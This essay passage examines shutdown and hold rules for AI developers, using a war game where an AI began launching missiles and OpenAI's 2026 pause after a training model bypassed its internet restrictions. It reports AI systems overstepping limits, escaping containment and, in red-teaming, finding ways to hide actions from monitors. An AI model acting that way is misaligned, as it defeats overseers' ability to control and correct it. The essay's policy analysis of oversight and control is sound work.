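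*Race Against the AI*, an essay from Harvard's Davis Center, describes a much shorter deadline in the 2018 session of a war game called Red Horizon. Up to 70 people play in four teams, representing the United States, China, Russia and NATO. That year, after a software crash, an AI took over the American team's forces and began to launch their nuclear missiles. The players had 50 seconds to stop it. A staff member cancelled the launches system by system and finished with about five seconds left. The players didn't need to weigh whether to stop the AI, since they could see the missiles' targets on a screen and waiting would have meant nuclear war. Carrying out the stop was difficult because no single button cancelled all the launches.

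None of these exercises can show how often organisations overreact. Their designers chose emergencies worth rehearsing, so a dramatic response was usually reasonable. The players did not sacrifice revenue or their careers by recommending a shutdown, and they knew that nobody would be hurt if they were wrong. Smith and colleagues collected what people said in discussion and did not score their decisions against a correct answer. None of the three accounts compared teams that had different amounts of time. A test of overreaction would need many teams, some facing a false alarm and others a real danger, with long and short deadlines assigned at random.

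## Deciding in advance: triggers, temporary holds and restart conditions

The players in these exercises had to invent a response during the emergency. A developer can do much of this work beforehand by writing a rule that links a trigger (a condition someone can check quickly) to a specific response.

When people write a shutdown rule in advance, they don't know which model will trigger it or whose launch it will delay, so nobody has a product to defend. They have time to estimate the losses, argue about the threshold and find out whether the company can cut a model off from the internet within minutes. When an alarm comes, the staff only have to decide whether the trigger has been met. This is a much smaller question than whether the model is dangerous enough to stop, and one engineer can answer it at night. The rule also protects that engineer if the alarm turns out to be false, because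 she followed the company's instructions.

Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, recommends similar preparation to governments. It observes that a crisis seldom produces new ways of governing and more often activates existing ones, which fits the American government's use of export controls in June. It cites the Kigali Amendment of 2016, an agreement to phase down a group of chemicals called HFCs, as an example of good preparation. A full draft, led by the United States, was ready years before enough countries wanted an agreement. The parallel is loose because nobody had to sign within hours. Chatham House also accepts that a plan is useless unless leaders are willing to follow it when it is needed.

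### A rule for the 48-hour case

A usable rule has to specify what triggers it, what happens first, who may order that step, when the hold ends, who reviews it, and what someone must show before the model runs normally again. The developer in the invented case could have written such a rule months before the alarm.

| Part | What the developer decides in advance |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The monitor flags a run in which the model went beyond a limit, and the engineer on duty can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false |
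| First response | Cut every copy off from the internet and the company's code, including copies in training |
| Who may order it | The engineer on duty, alone. A full shutdown needs three of five named managers, unless the cut-off fails, in which case the engineer stops every copy |
| Expiry | 24 hours. If there is no test result by then, the managers may extend the hold once, by 12 hours, or stop every copy |
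| Review | An engineer with no part in the launch runs a new test and reports to the managers |
| Restart condition | The new test clears the model, and the reviewer confirms that the model received the instruction during the test |

The alarm comes at nine on Tuesday. The engineer checks the saved configuration of the flagged runs, which might show that the instruction was missing. If the record is incomplete, she imposes the hold at half past nine and the reviewer starts the 12-hour test. During the hold, employees can still use the model for work that needs neither the internet nor the company's code. The result arrives that evening. If the test clears the model, normal work resumes. If it flags the model, the managers stop every copy except one in a sealed environment. Either way, they have all of Wednesday to decide about the launch.

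The first response is a hold because holding and testing had the lowest expected loss in the earlier comparison. One engineer can order a hold alone because it does little damage if she is wrong. A shutdown does more damage, so it requires a majority vote, which had the lowest average loss in the comparison of voting rules.

The rule should base what happens when the hold expires on the latest estimate of danger. If the hold simply lapsed after 24 hours, a manager who wanted the launch could delay the test and wait. Without a test result, the chance of danger would still be 24.6%, above the 10% threshold, so in this case the model should stop by default. After an alarm too weak to reach the threshold, the better default would be to let the model run.

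A developer's own rule cannot bind a regulator who demands an answer in six hours, but the developer can show the regulator the rule beforehand and ask whether this kind of hold would be acceptable. If Anthropic and the American government had agreed in May on what each would do about a reported jailbreak, they would not have had to negotiate it in 90 minutes in June.

### OpenAI's pause of September 2026

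When OpenAI paused training in September, it was already using a rule, introduced in August after the attack on Hugging Face, that set a trigger and a first response. When an automated alert reaches the responsible teams, they have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they must immediately pause the training run or evaluation (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the monitoring behind the rule covers all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. OpenAI extended the monitoring to any use of GPT-6 Astra with tools. The company estimates that monitoring adds 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

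Like the strong precautionary principle, this rule places the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. The burden is much easier to defend here because it applies only after an alert about one particular run, and failing to meet it results in a pause that the company can lift the same afternoon.

The rule soon faced a test when a research model in training got around its internet restrictions. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates this to 2 September, but OpenAI's own incident report gives 20 September, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI later said it resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which also points to 20 September.

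The monitor raised an alert, and a person acknowledged it after three minutes, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). An automatic stop then failed to end the run. OpenAI says this led to confusion about whether the run should have stopped at all, and someone ended it by hand after about two and a half hours. If the model was capable enough for the 30-minute rule to apply, the staff missed their own limit by about two hours.

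So OpenAI noticed the problem quickly and had a response ready, but people hesitated because they expected an automatic system to act. A rule that relies on an automatic stop should name someone to check that the stop has worked and to end the run by hand if it hasn't. The invented rule does this for the internet cut-off.

OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It announced this around 25 September. The company counts the pause from the 20th, when it ended the first run, so the other work may have stopped for less than 11 days.

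On the public evidence, pausing everything because of one run was proportionate, even though OpenAI called that run "a lot less severe" than earlier incidents. OpenAI had argued that training was safe on the assumption that the model could not reach the live internet. Once that assumption failed in one run, the company had reason to doubt it in any other run with similar controls. The usual milder response, cutting off the internet, was the measure that had just failed. The pause was also reversible and did not affect the public products. On the same evidence, the slow stop on the first day was the worse mistake.

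#### The restart condition and who checked it

OpenAI set two conditions for resuming: confirming that it had closed the gap, and doing more red-teaming, or attacking its own defences to find weaknesses. In the red-teaming, teams of AI agents tried to break out of their restricted environments and found previously unknown flaws in outside software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that these weaknesses let agents escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. If OpenAI had required only a repair of the original gap, it could have restarted without fixing them.

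But the condition to "perform more red-teaming" was loose, because a company can meet it whatever the testing finds. A stricter condition would have required a result, such as no agent escaping undetected in a set number of attempts. OpenAI said afterwards that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That is reassuring about easy routes but doesn't show how many difficult ones remain.

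The model that caused the incident did not return to training. OpenAI planned a new run with additional alignment work, even though the existing reward signal had penalized the behaviour. Training and internal use of the other models resumed on 1 October, with no internet access during training.

OpenAI judged for itself whether it had met its conditions. METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that evaluate AI safety, had examined its internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. On 22 October they reported several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Three weeks after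 the restart, outsiders therefore still had to rely on the company's own account of an important part of its defences. The flaws came from the earlier review, so they don't show that the September repairs were faulty.

### How far rules already exist

Few organizations have published a trigger as specific as OpenAI's. The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. It defines loss of control as a failure of human oversight to constrain an AI system, with consequences that could be catastrophic. The report also found that the companies' safety frameworks had no consistent approach to escalation, and recommended that developers write escalation procedures and practise them regularly. OpenAI's rule of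 August 2026 fills part of this gap for one company, but it doesn't cover when a government should step in.

China has the most developed emergency system of the places compared by Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, though it was built mainly for other disasters. Chinese law divides any emergency into four phases:

1. prevention and preparedness
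2. monitoring and early warning
3. response and rescue
4. recovery and reconstruction

In February 2025, China's national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidelines issued that September apply the four phases to generative AI services and sort incidents into four levels of severity. Zhang and colleagues point out that Chinese AI rules still mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, not catastrophes. They want regulators to require frontier safety policies, in which a developer commits in advance to apply particular safeguards once a model reaches a dangerous capability. They say the core of such a policy belongs to the first two phases. It would help a developer notice and prepare for danger, but someone would still have to write the rules for ending a shutdown.

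American states have so far focused on requiring companies to disclose their plans and report incidents. California requires a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York's law allows 72 hours for safety incidents. The EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models allows two days after a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five after a serious cybersecurity breach. These reports may help a government respond to a long emergency, but they would arrive long after the decision in a case like OpenAI's, where there was only half an hour to act usefully.

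Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model from the European market, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability*. This could keep a dangerous model from European customers. But the power does not obviously extend to stopping the copies that a company's own staff are training or testing, because a model still in the laboratory isn't on the market.

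Of the forty instruments in Perez's survey, seven are binding, and these leave open when a stopped system may run again. They also don't fully explain how the people involved should coordinate a stop or what evidence they must preserve. Some provisions cover the means of stopping a system, such as the EU AI Act's requirement that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems with a "stop" button or something similar. But a button is little help if nobody knows who may press it or on what evidence. The United States Congress had not filled this gap by October 2026, although a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act was introduced in July. Perez proposes a duty to keep every part of an agentic system stoppable, an emergency power to order a stop at the level of computing infrastructure, and a right for supervisors and independent evaluators to see the evidence.

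### Events that nobody foresaw

A rule written months in advance may not fit the situation that arises. Nobody can list every way a new model might misbehave, and staff who are used to following a list may ignore a danger that isn't on it.

The best protection is to define the trigger by what the model has reached, not by its motives. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, recommend focusing on where people use a system, what it has the means to do and what it is permitted to do, because experts understand these better than they understand a model's inclinations. One such trigger is "a copy that should be offline has contacted an outside computer." It works whether the model disobeyed, misunderstood or malfunctioned, and nobody needs to have predicted how the copy would make the connection. OpenAI's monitor caught the September incident within minutes even though the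 company had not known about the gap.

Stix and colleagues also worry about the opposite error. If nobody agrees on what loss of control means, people may raise the alarm over minor events, and others may stop believing the warnings. They propose three degrees of loss of control. A "deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard, but not impossible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

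These degrees are useful for deciding how drastic a response should be, but they make poor triggers. They depend on how much harm an event does and how hard it is to stop, and the engineers know neither on Tuesday morning. A trigger has to rest on something they can see at the time, and it has to fire while the event is at most a deviation, when a hold can still contain it.

Some dangers will not set off a trigger because they arise where nobody is monitoring. OpenAI said in August that its monitoring had focused on internal use of its most advanced models and on their main training runs, which it had considered the riskiest work, and had not covered every run. The engineer on duty should therefore be free to impose a hold without a trigger, as long as she records her reasons and the hold is subject to the same expiry and review as a triggered one.

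### Automatic shutdown and false alarms

Constantin reports that OpenAI told two members of Congress on 2 September 2026 that it was building automated shutdown. The company wants graded responses to misbehaviour, ending in a fully automatic stop for severe cases. An automatic stop would avoid delays when people hesitate or are asleep. One objection is that it would also act on every false alarm, with nobody to notice that the evidence looks odd.

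How serious this is depends on what the machine does automatically. Suppose the developer in the invented case adds a second monitor. Like the first, it flags 80% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones, and its mistakes are independent of the first monitor's. The table shows what would happen with 20,000 models, 2% of them dangerous.

| Alarm from | Dangerous models | Safe models | Chance of danger | Automatic response |
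|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both monitors | 256 | 49 | 84% | Stop every copy |
| One monitor | 128 | 1,862 | 6% | Hold and test |
| Neither | 16 | 17,689 | 0.1% | Carry on |

With one monitor and an automatic shutdown after every alarm, the developer would needlessly stop 980 safe models. With two monitors and graded responses, it would stop 49 safe models, and the number of dangerous models that raised no alarm would fall from 80 to 16. However, almost one safe model in ten would lose internet access for half a day. Such a hold is barely worth having at a 6% chance of danger, and staff may come to resent it.

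The second monitor adds nothing, however, if both read the same faulty record. An abrupt stop can also do damage, so the machine should follow a safe stopping sequence where one exists, and somebody has to be ready to take over if it fails, as it did in September. Automation is most useful for the first response, because a hold is easy to reverse and delay can do serious harm. People can then decide on any longer or more drastic measures.

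### Rules that give way when they bind

A company that writes its own rules can also abolish them. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported at the time that under the new version Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change supports critics of voluntary rules, because Anthropic released itself from the pledge in the situation where pausing would have hurt it most, when rivals were close behind.

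A developer that has abandoned a pledge to pause for months has no comparable reason to abandon a pledge to hold for 12 hours. The case for dropping the long pledge is that if one developer stops and its rivals carry on, the world may be no safer and the more careful company loses its influence. This argument doesn't apply to a 12-hour hold, because no competitor can take a market in that time.

Vague commitments survive more easily because it is hard to prove that anyone has broken them. OpenAI promises to respond, including by slowing or stopping, whenever it finds that going ahead would pose an "unacceptable safety risk", and cites its August pause as an example. But the promise has no trigger, so outsiders could not have shown that OpenAI broke it if the company had carried on in August. They can tell that the September run went on too long because they can check a 30-minute limit against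 the clock.

A developer can make its rule harder to drop by publishing it, announcing changes some months before they take effect, and allowing no changes while a hold is in force. Outside evaluators working inside the company could report a breach. Perez notes that Dario Amodei proposed such evaluators in September 2026 and that Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the arrangement. That commitment, like the rule, is voluntary. Only a law would take the choice away from the company, and existing laws mostly don't cover the decision.

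### Holds that never end

The last objection is that a temporary hold can quietly become permanent. Whoever lifts it will take the blame if the model then does harm, while nobody gets into trouble for asking for another week.

The main cases of 2026 don't support this. Fable 5 came back after 19 days, and OpenAI's training resumed after 11. But these were among the most valuable models in the world, and their owners pushed hard to get them back. A research model with no customers could stay switched off for much longer without anyone complaining. A model that never comes back also doesn't prove that a temporary hold became permanent without anyone deciding it should, since OpenAI openly decided not to resume training the model from the September incident.

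A hold needs both a restart condition, so that it doesn't end while the danger remains, and an end date, so that it doesn't last forever if nobody works on meeting the condition. In August OpenAI kept a significant number of its Astra runs paused until they met a new security standard. That hold had a condition but no date, but the company moved its safety and alignment work to the new environments first, so the people best placed to find remaining problems could resume work.

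For government holds, Chatham House recommends emergency powers that start under conditions defined in advance, allow temporary restrictions, and remain subject to scrutiny and limits set by the courts. The open-ended order against Fable 5 had none of these features. A regulator could instead set a three-day hold and publish what the developer must show. To extend the hold, it would have to give a new reason, such as a test still in progress, and get approval from someone more senior than the official who ordered it.
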